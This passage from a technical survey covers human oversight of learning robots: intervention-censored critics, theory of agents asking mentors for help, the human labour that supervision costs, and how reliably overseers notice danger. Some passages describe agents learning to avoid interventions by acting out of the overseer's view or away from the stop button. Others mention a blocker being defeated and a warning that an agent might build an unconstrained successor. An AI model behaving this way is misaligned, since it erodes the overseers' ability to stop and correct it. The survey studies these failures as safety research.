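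An agent that learns to avoid interventions learns the wrong lesson when it can make them less frequent without removing the reason for them. For example, the packing arm might learn to pass a colleague on the side that the overseer cannot see. Some interventions are also unrelated to the arm's behaviour, such as when the overseer stops it to clean the bench. An arm that learned to work far from the stop button would be interrupted less often for such reasons, but it would also be harder to stop in an emergency.

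### Withholding credit for a rescue

*TORL-VLA* (2026) tries to keep its robot from relying on human rescue by changing how value spreads back to earlier steps. The robot uses fingertip touch sensors to adjust the movements proposed by a vision-language-action model. If a bad grasp leads to a takeover and the human then completes the task, an ordinary critic may credit the grasp with the success. The system therefore trains a second, *intervention-censored* critic alongside the ordinary one.

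The robot acts in chunks of $K$ steps. The log records whether the policy or the human controlled each step, and a marker $m$ is 1 if a chunk controlled mostly by the policy comes just before one controlled mostly by the human. For a chunk that does not end the episode, the censored critic learns the target

$$y = R - c_{\text{int}}\,m + (1-m)\,\gamma^K Q_{\text{ic}}(s',a')$$

where $R$ is the reward during the chunk, $c_{\text{int}}$ is a charge for the takeover and $Q_{\text{ic}}(s',a')$ is the censored critic's own estimate for the next chunk. Suppose a grasp earns no immediate reward, the next estimate is 0.8, $\gamma^K$ is 0.9 and the charge is 0.1. If no takeover follows, the target is 0.72. If one does, it is −0.1, however well the human finishes the job. The human's own steps stay in the training data, so the robot can still learn the recovery.

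The censored critic counterbalances the ordinary critic, whose value the policy still maximises. The policy is penalised only if its adjusted movement has a lower censored value than the movement the large model proposed, so there may be no penalty if both would lead to a takeover. The rule can also be too harsh, because an old grasp keeps its low target even after the robot has learned to recover from it alone.

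The researchers tested the robot on placing a cup in a tight holder, closing a latch and moving an egg, with 30 attempts at each and no human help. It succeeded 30, 29 and 30 times. Without the censored critic, it succeeded in about nine attempts out of ten and took longer to learn to close the latch. Over 90 attempts, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance in the tests, but repeatedly testing one trained policy cannot show how much results vary between training runs. RLT, which lacks both the censored critic and the touch sensing, succeeded 26, 25 and 25 times. In three of its five failures with the egg, it broke the egg by gripping too hard.

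*TORL-VLA* assumes that a takeover reliably means the robot was about to fail. If the person overseeing the packing arm took over to clean the bench, its rule would withhold credit from a good movement.

### Many ways never to be stopped

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyse how much an agent can learn from avoiding interventions alone. They describe a policy by its *occupancy* $d(s,a)$, which is the share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. If the overseer intervenes with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the policy's intervention rate is

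$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible occupancies form a many-sided solid, and because $I$ is linear, those with the lowest rate form one of its faces. If the overseer stops every departure from a single best policy, that face is a single point, and avoiding interventions is enough to learn the task. If the overseer stops only one dangerous action, the face is large. For the packing arm, it would include working quickly and safely, working slowly, and doing nothing. All three have an intervention rate of zero, so they cannot be told apart by the overseer's interventions.

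RLIF uses a learning algorithm that favours random behaviour as long as it doesn't cost reward. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, if some policy is never stopped, this amounts in the limit to giving every permitted action a reward of zero and acting as randomly as possible. Their alternative, RIFT, starts from an earlier policy $\pi_0$, which might come from demonstrations, and charges the agent for departing from it:

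$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 0}\gamma^t\Bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr)\right]$$

The last term measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\omega$ sets its weight. Keeping the arm still would differ greatly from the packing demonstrations, so it would no longer be among the best solutions.

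In a simulated moon landing, a program stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. In a separate test with the same craft, the program stopped any action that was clearly worse than the best one. RLIF landed successfully in 62% of attempts and RIFT in 99%. When the stops came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. RIFT still succeeded in 95% of attempts when the program missed 99% of the steps where it should have intervened, though these misses could not hurt anyone because the landings were simulated.

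The proof covers less than these results. It shows that RIFT cannot have a higher intervention rate than the earlier policy, but not that it will do the task better. Starting from a policy that had learned only from interventions and succeeded nearly 50% of the time, RIFT made little difference. When the overseeing program checked only the craft's horizontal movement, some RIFT policies crashed because the program never stopped them for descending too fast. All the overseers were programs, so these tests did not include the inconsistent timing of real people.

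Pronovost and colleagues also found that an emergency stop can act as an unintended penalty. If the algorithm treats a stop as the end of the episode, the agent loses the reward it would have earned later. In one test, they set the penalty for interventions to zero and rewarded the agent only for staying close to its earlier policy. The agent still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore let the value estimate continue past the stop. With an expected future value of 50 and a discount factor of 0.99, a stop with a penalty of 1 then has a target of 48.5 instead of −1.

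*TORL-VLA* does the opposite at a takeover, where its censored critic deliberately cuts off the future value. The cases differ because nobody completes the task after an emergency stop, so the future value is an estimate of what the agent's own policy would have earned, whereas after a takeover the estimate may include the human's success. If an overseer sometimes presses the stop button and sometimes steers the packing arm to the box, the engineer would have to record which happened and train on the two differently.

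## What can be proved about agents that ask for help

The proof that Q-learning is safely interruptible requires the agent to keep trying every action, including the dangerous ones. Most proofs about learning require this too. They put an upper bound on the agent's *regret*, which is the reward it loses by not having followed a better policy from the start. A good algorithm has *sublinear* regret, meaning its total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so the average regret per step goes to zero.

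Sublinear regret is reassuring only if the agent can recover from every error. Suppose an agent that runs for $T$ steps has a $1/\sqrt{T}$ chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The average chance per step goes to zero as $T$ grows, as sublinear regret requires. But with $T = 10{,}000$, the chance is 1% per step, and the probability of getting through all the steps without a catastrophe is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or less than one in $10^{43}$.

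Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming that someone resets the agent after each episode, or that it can get from any state to any other. Some instead compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. By that standard, a robot arm that has broken itself performs optimally, because no policy could do better with a broken arm.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

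Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the assumption that errors are recoverable and give the agent a *mentor*, an overseer who acts only when asked. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose action then takes effect. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs, and the regret compares this product with the mentor's:

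$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\bigl(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\bigr) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The total expected regret has to go to zero as $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps at which the agent asks. The agent never observes a payoff, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how probable it was.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

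Without further assumptions, an agent cannot meet both goals. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent never asks for help, or asks at a rate that goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in the worst case the agent almost certainly would not survive, although the mentor certainly would.

The proof divides the possible inputs, here the numbers from 0 to 1, into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Both are safe at the borders between sections, so the safe action can differ from one section to the next without a sudden jump in danger. The agent therefore learns nothing about neighbouring sections from an answer in one. The number of sections grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent has to guess in most sections, but more slowly than $T$, so it visits each one many times.

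Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, and the danger of the wrong action changes by at most 1 per unit of input. A wrong action then causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. But the agent guesses wrong in about half of the at least 9,000 sections it has not asked about, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about $e^{-11}$, or one in 60,000.

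### Fewer mistakes, and cheaper ones

The agent can survive if it limits both the number of its mistakes and the danger of each one. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has a separate part for each purpose:

1. It keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following. At random steps it asks the mentor, then lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently. It draws a policy according to these weights, and that policy proposes an action.
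2. It searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar input in which the mentor took the proposed action. If even that input is too far away, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

The second part carries the argument. It relies on an assumption called *local generalization*, which says that the mentor's action for one input is almost as safe for a similar input:

$$\bigl|\mu_t\bigl(x, \pi^m(x)\bigr) - \mu_t\bigl(x, \pi^m(x')\bigr)\bigr| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

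When the agent acts wrongly without asking, the mentor has already taken the same action for a nearby input $x'$, so the added danger is at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. If the danger can rise by at most 100 percentage points per centimetre, an example 0.1 mm away limits the added danger to 1 percentage point.

The total added danger is at most the number of mistakes times the danger of each. For inputs with $n$ dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives

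$$\underbrace{T^{\frac{1}{2n+1}}}_{\text{mistakes}} \times \underbrace{T^{-\frac{2}{2n+1}}}_{\text{danger of each}} = T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}$$

The agent makes more mistakes in a longer run, but the risk from each one shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. With one dimension and a million steps, the agent would make about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of 1%. The agent eventually asks about unfamiliar inputs only rarely, because a limited space has room for only so many inputs that are far apart.

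Unlike an ordinary novelty score, this test can catch the cleaning robot's familiar but deadly stair. If the mentor has always turned away from the edge, the record contains no nearby example of rolling forward, so the algorithm asks for help. The record includes only the mentor's answers, so the robot's own safe trips past the stair don't count.

### Cases that break the assumptions

The theorem compares the agent with the mentor, so it guarantees little if the mentor is careless. If the packing arm's overseer made a fatal choice once in a million decisions, the overseer's chance of getting through a million decisions (about 28 hours of work) without one would be 37%, and an agent with no regret would do no better. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy that depends only on the input. Two overseers who work alternate shifts and disagree about how close the arm may come to a hand would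 violate this requirement.

Local generalization fails where danger changes abruptly. In later work, Plaut and colleagues discuss the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly at 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot would not be similar to a 3 mm spot in the sense the theorem needs, even though their sizes are close. Plaut and colleagues respond that a better description of the X-ray would place the two far apart. The agent does not need to know that description or the value of $L$, but it must be able to measure distances under that description correctly.

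The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a policy giving each possible combination of answers. The class of rules "stop if a hand is within $d$ centimetres" has a VC dimension of 1, because any rule that stops for the farther of two hands also stops for the nearer. If new products never stopped arriving, each with a handling rule unrelated to the others, the class of possible policies would have an infinite VC dimension, and the agent would have to ask about every product.

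A finite VC dimension is enough only if the inputs are reasonably spread out. A colleague who kept moving a hand towards the exact distance at which the arm was unsure could violate this condition. If an opponent chooses the inputs this way, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of how many mistakes an opponent can force. Even the simple stopping rules above have an infinite Littlestone dimension if the distance can take any value.

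### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 theorem compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the mentor would have reached a better situation. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes this limitation. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. An agent that can learn which action is which only by trying one has to guess.

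They let the agent and the mentor start from the same state and go their separate ways. If $s_t^m$ are the states the mentor reaches and $s_t$ those the agent reaches, the regret splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \bigl[r(s_t^m, \pi^m(s_t^m)) - r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t))\bigr]}_{\text{from being in worse states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\sum_t \bigl[r(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - r(s_t, a_t)\bigr]}_{\text{from acting worse in them}}$$

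The proof reuses the guarantee about catastrophes to bound the first part. Since the agent never observes payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever they are, and the guarantee holds for every admissible payoff function at once. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the probabilities of moving between states. A small total regret $\rho_T$ in the catastrophe problem then means that the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given set of good states. With rewards between 0 and 1, being in worse states lowers the agent's reward by at most $\rho_T$ per step, or $T\rho_T$ in all, which is sublinear in $T$ because $\rho_T$ goes to zero.

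The second part is also sublinear, so the agent earns nearly as much as the mentor while its questions become rare, even though nobody resets it. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first such proof for an unlimited environment. They describe two results from 2019 that allowed irreversible actions but assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every state.

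The agent becomes independent slowly. The upper bound on the share of steps at which it asks for help shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Ignoring constants, a one-dimensional problem needs $10^8$ steps before this bound falls to 1%, which would take the packing arm 116 days. A ten-dimensional problem needs $10^{44}$ steps. The algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected beforehand could improve these figures considerably.

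### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, need no measure of similarity. Their agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It updates the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. It then collects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a level $\beta$, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

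$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is correct. With $\beta$ close to 1, even improbable models can veto an action.

Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so it sometimes lets a mentor act. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would achieve. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin and one action earns more, the agent learns to favour that one.

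The safety theorem applies to any event $E$ that has never happened and that the agent's models can detect. Nobody has to tell the agent what $E$ is. The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that is identical to the true model $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can make $\mu_E$ less probable relative to $\mu$. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ is always among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either chooses another action or defers.

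The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the initial probability of $\mu_E$ divided by $w(\mu)$. If the true model starts at 1% and $\mu_E$ is a thousand times less probable, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 0.9999999. The theorem also needs the true model to be on the list. A workplace too complicated for any listed model to describe would violate this, and with a list long enough to make that unlikely, the calculations become impossible in practice.

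### Golden handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar result more simply. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its initial beliefs allow for a reward as low as $-L$, where $L$ is now a large number chosen by the engineer. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

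The proof again uses worlds in which a new event brings disaster. If $P$ is the probability that the reward will be $-L$ from now on, the expected value is at most

$$1 - (L+1)P$$

This is −1 or lower once $P$ reaches $2/(L+1)$, so with $L = 999$, the agent calls the mentor at a probability of just 0.2%. The agent's initial beliefs give more probability to worlds that a short program can describe, so it gives some weight to a simple event even if the event has never happened. If a program of $K$ bits can recognise the event, setting $L$ to at least $2^{K+C}$, for some constant $C$, ensures that the agent is never the first to cause it, and each additional bit doubles the required $L$.

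Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen prove how quickly the agent becomes competitive with the best of several mentors. It is competitive on all but about $T^{2/3}$ of its first $T$ steps, but the schedule behind this result requires the mentors to act often. At step $t$, an agent acting by itself hands control to the mentors with probability $t^{-1/3}$, for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the mentors would still control about 70% of steps around the millionth.

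The agent cannot be computed exactly, and it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop. Their theorem requires that mentors never cause a catastrophe, even from situations that the agent created. It does not require them to recognise every catastrophe, as the blocking scheme of 2017 did.

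### From the theorems to the packing bench

All of these models assume that the state doesn't change while the agent waits for an answer. The agent sees the state, asks, receives the mentor's action and only then acts. But the packing arm makes its next decision a tenth of a second later, before a person could answer, so it would have to ask before starting a movement, or be able to stop safely and wait.

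Having a safe option to do nothing can partly replace a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain, which always earns zero. The policy works on familiar inputs but can do unlimited damage on others. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because trying the policy is never safe. When inputs are drawn from a fixed distribution, their algorithm achieves sublinear regret. It abstains on inputs far from the familiar ones and tries the policy on closer ones until the evidence shows that the policy does harm there. The algorithm therefore learns by causing limited damage, which would be unacceptable if the damage were an injury.

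The mentor must answer correctly as well as promptly, and people make errors. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues records a wrong answer as an example of what the mentor considers safe. The same action can then pass the familiarity test in every similar situation, so the agent can repeat the mentor's error many times without supervision.

Measuring similarity is at least as difficult. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their agent needs, in effect, a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has built. An engineer could train a network to place camera images close together when they are equally dangerous, but would need examples of danger. No measure of distance between images can detect a hand that the camera cannot see.

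## How much human time oversight takes

The theorems about asking for help count an agent's questions, but not the hours a person spends on them. Saunders and colleagues estimated those hours for their blocking scheme of 2017. The human time needed to train the blocker is

$$C = t \times m \times k$$

where $t$ is the average time the human takes to judge one observation, $k$ is the number of catastrophic proposals the blocker needs as examples, and $m$ is the number of observations the human sees for each such proposal. In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough:

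$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 166 \times 120 = 15{,}936\ \text{s} \approx 4.4\ \text{hours}$$

A person needs at least about 0.1 seconds per observation. The packing arm makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so its overseer would work at this limit all day. The number of examples depends on how hard the danger is to recognise, and Pong's forbidden zone was very easy to recognise. The ratio $m$ depends on the agent and can vary a thousandfold.

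### Why a safer agent costs more to oversee

After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, and $m$ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

$$0.8\ \text{s} \times 100{,}000 \times 120 = 9{,}600{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 110\ \text{days}$$

of watching day and night, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts. The blocker's examples of danger come from the agent's own dangerous proposals, and a careful agent makes few of them. The safer the agent, the more it costs to train its blocker.

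A careful agent may still need a blocker, because it may have learned its caution in a similar environment, and nobody can be certain that the caution carries over to the new one. The engineer also cannot collect all the examples early, while the agent is still reckless and each example takes little human time to collect. In Road Runner, the strategy that defeated the blocker appeared only after 16 million frames.

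The human may also have to wait for the agent to reach the danger. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing those frames would take a person at least a year. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years without a break.

For the packing arm, $m$ is 10,000. If the arm ran slowly enough to give the human 0.8 seconds per decision, 120 examples would take 267 hours. If only one danger in a hundred involved someone's fingers, 120 examples of that kind would take a hundred times as long. The rarest danger that the blocker must recognise therefore determines how much human time oversight takes.

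### Which part of the cost each remedy reduces

Sample-efficient learning reduces the number of observations the human must watch before the agent has met every danger. However, a fast learner soon stops proposing dangerous actions, which raises $m$, and Saunders and colleagues warn that this can increase the human's work. This conflict doesn't arise when training is short enough for a person to watch all of it, because no blocker is needed. HIL-SERL trained robots on most of its tasks in one to two and a half hours, whereas the packing arm, at full speed, would need 33 hours just to propose 120 dangerous actions.

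Starting from demonstrations has a similar mixed effect. It shortens training by skipping much of the clumsy early phase, but that is also when the agent proposes dangerous actions most often.

Training an agent in simulation to look for catastrophes, as Saunders and colleagues suggest, would reduce $m$ directly. If half of its proposals were dangerous, 120 examples would take just over three minutes to label. But the simulator would have to contain the right dangers and show them realistically enough for the blocker to recognise them on the real machine.

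A human who is called only when the predictor raises an alarm has fewer observations to judge. With the predictor considered earlier, about 1 in 100 of the packing arm's alarms would be real, so labelling 120 examples would take under three hours instead of 267. The arm would still have to run for about 34 hours, and the blocker would get no examples of the dangers the predictor missed.

Saunders and colleagues therefore require that such a system never miss a new kind of catastrophe. It must either block the action itself or make sure the human is watching. In some environments, it could block any suspicious action at once and let the human judge it later, so nobody would have to be on call. They also suggest asking the human to explain why an action was catastrophic, which takes more time per label but may reduce the number of examples needed.

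### Watching, correcting and resetting

In most recent work with real robots, a person stays for the whole of training to watch the robot, correct it and put the objects back after each attempt. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that every trial on a real robot involves resets, supervision and wear.

Many papers report the time people spend correcting but not the time they spend watching. The 0.77% human control reported for UniIntervene++ amounts to 28 seconds in an hour, but someone who watched for the whole hour would spend 130 times as long. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the need to watch constantly limits both how long robots can train and how many can train at once.

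Two studies show how human oversight changes with many robots. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 robots practised packing phones into boxes for just under seven hours, and nobody corrected them. The table compares these studies with three earlier ones.

| Training | Correcting | Other human work |
|---|---|---|
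| Pong with a blocker | 120 blocked proposals | Watching every frame for about 4.5 hours |
| HIL-SERL | Share of steps falls to zero | Watching throughout, for 1 to 6 hours per task |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% of steps | Watching, and building the automatic assistants |
| HELP | 134 to 352 recoveries per task and round | One person watching and resetting twelve robots |
| Learning from Fleet Experience | None during the run | 9,834 labels and resets, and safety monitoring |

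In *HELP*, a floor operator watched the robots, reset them and pressed a key when one needed correcting. A second person, the teleoperator, then steered that robot remotely through a virtual-reality interface. Learning to do this well often takes weeks or months, and a count of interventions doesn't include that time. The test-tube task needed 652 recoveries over two rounds. If each took a minute, the teleoperator would have spent about 11 hours correcting robots, in addition to the floor operator's time.

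Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as the improvement per unit of human labour and time, but in their main comparison they count recoveries instead of hours. They trained policies on the same recoveries with and without selected stretches of the robots' unaided work. Adding these stretches made the gain in success rate 2.2 times as large on average. All the success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 attempts each. If so, the smallest of the seven ratios, 1.5, depends on a single extra success.

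With 96 robots, resets took a lot of human time even without corrections. The fleet completed an episode every 2.5 seconds, and after each one a person had to record whether it had succeeded and prepare the next. This would keep eight people constantly busy if it took 20 seconds per episode, or 24 people if it took a minute. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were working. Faults took up 1.3% of the robots' time, so most of the idle time went on resets and other pauses, at about 75 seconds per episode.

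A falling intervention rate may therefore free less time than it seems to. *ARMADA* (2025), a system that detects failures and lets people share control of several robots, reduced its intervention rate by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining. Sirius, the earlier system for learning from corrections, reduced its rate by 8.8 points, although *ARMADA* had started with more interventions and so had more room to improve. The researchers infer that the same people could then look after more robots, but this holds only if nobody has to watch the robots between interventions.

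### One person, several robots

Suppose each robot needs six interventions an hour and each takes one minute. Ten robots would fill the person's whole hour. With eight, the person would be busy 80% of the time, which sounds manageable, but some calls will arrive while the person is helping another robot. If calls come at random and their lengths vary randomly around the average, a simple queue gives an average wait of

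$$W = \frac{u}{1-u}\,s = \frac{0.8}{0.2} \times 1\ \text{minute} = 4\ \text{minutes}$$

where $u$ is the share of time the person is busy and $s$ is the average length of an intervention.

This formula assumes that calls keep coming at the same rate however many robots are waiting. If each robot instead stops and makes no calls while it waits, the average wait for eight robots falls to about 1.1 minutes, but 59% of calls still come while the person is busy. Even with two robots, about one call in eleven does. If the person also needed 30 seconds to understand each new situation when switching between robots, eight robots would require 72 minutes of work an hour.

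A robot with only seconds of lead time, such as the packing arm, must therefore stop itself while it waits for help. In *HELP*, a robot that receives a takeover signal discards its planned actions and stands by until the teleoperator's controls connect. If the robot can brake in time and standing still is safe, the delay wastes working time but doesn't cause an injury.

### Return on human effort

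If the robots can wait safely, someone still has to decide which of them to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, study this problem for $N$ robots and $M$ people, and measure the result by the *return on human effort*, the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{total reward earned by all the robots}}{1 + \text{total human time spent helping}}$$

Suppose ten people look after 100 robots for 10,000 steps. The robots complete 1,000 tasks worth 1 each, and the people spend 20,000 steps in total helping them. With human time counted in hundreds of steps, as in the experiments, the return is $0.1 \times 1{,}000/201$, or about 0.5. If the calculation counted all the time the ten people were on duty, the return would be about 0.1.

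The measure also divides the reward per robot by the effort per person, so it doubles when the same work is split among twice as many people. This makes it better for comparing ways to assign a fixed team than for deciding how many people to employ.

When assigning people, their method gives priority to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to those whose policy is most uncertain, and then to those at greatest risk of failing. At the beginning, however, it leaves failed robots idle so that people can spend their time on corrections, which the policy can learn from. In simulation, with 100 robots and ten trained programs in place of people, the method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other methods.

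The advantage was less consistent when Hoque and colleagues tested the trained policies without further corrections. Two-legged robots completed 771 runs, compared with 746 when help during training had gone to robots at random. Four-legged robots completed 257 runs, compared with 207. In a task with a robotic hand, the policy trained with random help had more successes, 7,360 compared with 6,033.

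With one supervisor for 100 walking robots, the robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. Increasing the number of supervisors from 25 to 50 made little difference. In a test with four real robot arms and two people, the method's advantage over the others was small. People choose arbitrarily between equally good ways to push a block, so a policy trained on their choices can be uncertain even when it doesn't need help. The model assumes that people understand each robot's situation perfectly and switch between robots without delay.

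People may struggle to keep up with larger fleets of real robots. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the researchers first trained robots on five tasks by letting people take over. Each robot collected data for the same amount of time, regardless of fleet size. Adding robots helped at first, but success levelled off on two of the harder tasks and declined on a third. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to monitor and correct so many robots, although the recorded data also changed as the fleet grew.

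The robots then improved without corrections. After a failure, the system searches the fleet's successful attempts for moments that resemble the seconds before the failure, and trains the policy more often on what the robots did in those moments. The average success rate rose from 81% to 97%. This works because the robots can fail repeatedly at packing a phone without hurting anyone.

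## How reliable the human overseer is

Where a failure could injure someone, oversight helps only if the overseer succeeds at the moment of danger. The overseer has to notice the danger, judge that it calls for an intervention, act in time and choose an action that makes things better. If an anomaly predictor raises the alarm, the chance of averting a danger is

$$P(\text{averted}) = r \times p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{judge}} \times p_{\text{in time}} \times p_{\text{correct}}$$

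where $r$ is the predictor's recall and each later factor is the probability of success given that everything before it went well.

Because the five factors multiply, the packing arm's overseer would avert only 77% of the dangers even if each factor were 95%. For the overseer to let through only one danger in 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, each factor would have to be about 99.997%. Most of the evidence on these factors comes from people searching pictures or sitting in driving simulators. It shows how large the weaknesses can be, but it doesn't give the rates for someone supervising a robot.

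### Noticing a rare danger

Psychologists study noticing with visual search tasks, in which a person looks for a target, such as a letter T among Ls, and reports whether it is there. People miss a target more often when it is rare, even if it is no harder to see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect with driving hazards, moving displays and medical images.

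Professional training does not remove the problem. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although some of those misses must be due to difficult images rather than rarity.

The packing arm's dangerous decisions are a hundred times rarer than the rarest targets in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. The overseer also has less time to look, because a dangerous swing is over in a second or two. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, whereas older vigilance experiments had people watch for brief signals. Watching a robot is therefore closer to the vigilance task, and those experiments also suggest that people detect rare signals less often.

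Wandering attention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T, which appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses of rare targets. The study relied on self-reports, and nobody can randomly assign people to be distracted, so the causal claim depends on the statistical model.

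People also find it harder to notice a danger they know only in general terms. In an experiment in *How did I miss that?* (2017), observers searched for specific objects and for anything in certain categories. When the category targets were the rarer kind, observers missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. An overseer watching for "anything that could hurt someone" is searching for a category, which is the harder task.

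### Judging whether to step in

When an alarm sounds, the overseer still has to decide whether the danger is real. With the predictor considered earlier, only about 1 in 100 of the packing arm's alarms is real, so someone who dismissed every alarm would be right about 99% of the time. Earlier warnings can be even harder to judge, because nothing may look wrong yet. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, warns that drivers may take an early request to resume control for a false alarm and decide not to respond.

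A predictor with lower recall could protect people better if it also raised fewer false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures missed 30% of targets when 1 picture in 100 contained one. Suppose an overseer likewise dismisses 30% of real alarms when 1 alarm in 100 is real. With a predictor whose recall is 99%, the overseer would recognise 69% of all dangers. A stricter threshold that allowed only six false alarms an hour would lower the recall to 86%, but about one alarm in three would be real. If the overseer then dismissed only 10% of real alarms, they would recognise 77% of all dangers. The 10% is an assumption, and judging alarms may differ from searching pictures, but the example shows why an engineer should test the predictor and the human together.

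The opposite error is to rely on the machine too much. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. According to the 2019 report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The trained operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

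The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to watch a system less closely because it usually works. We can't estimate how often overseers fail from a single crash, but this one shows that training and legal responsibility do not guarantee attention.

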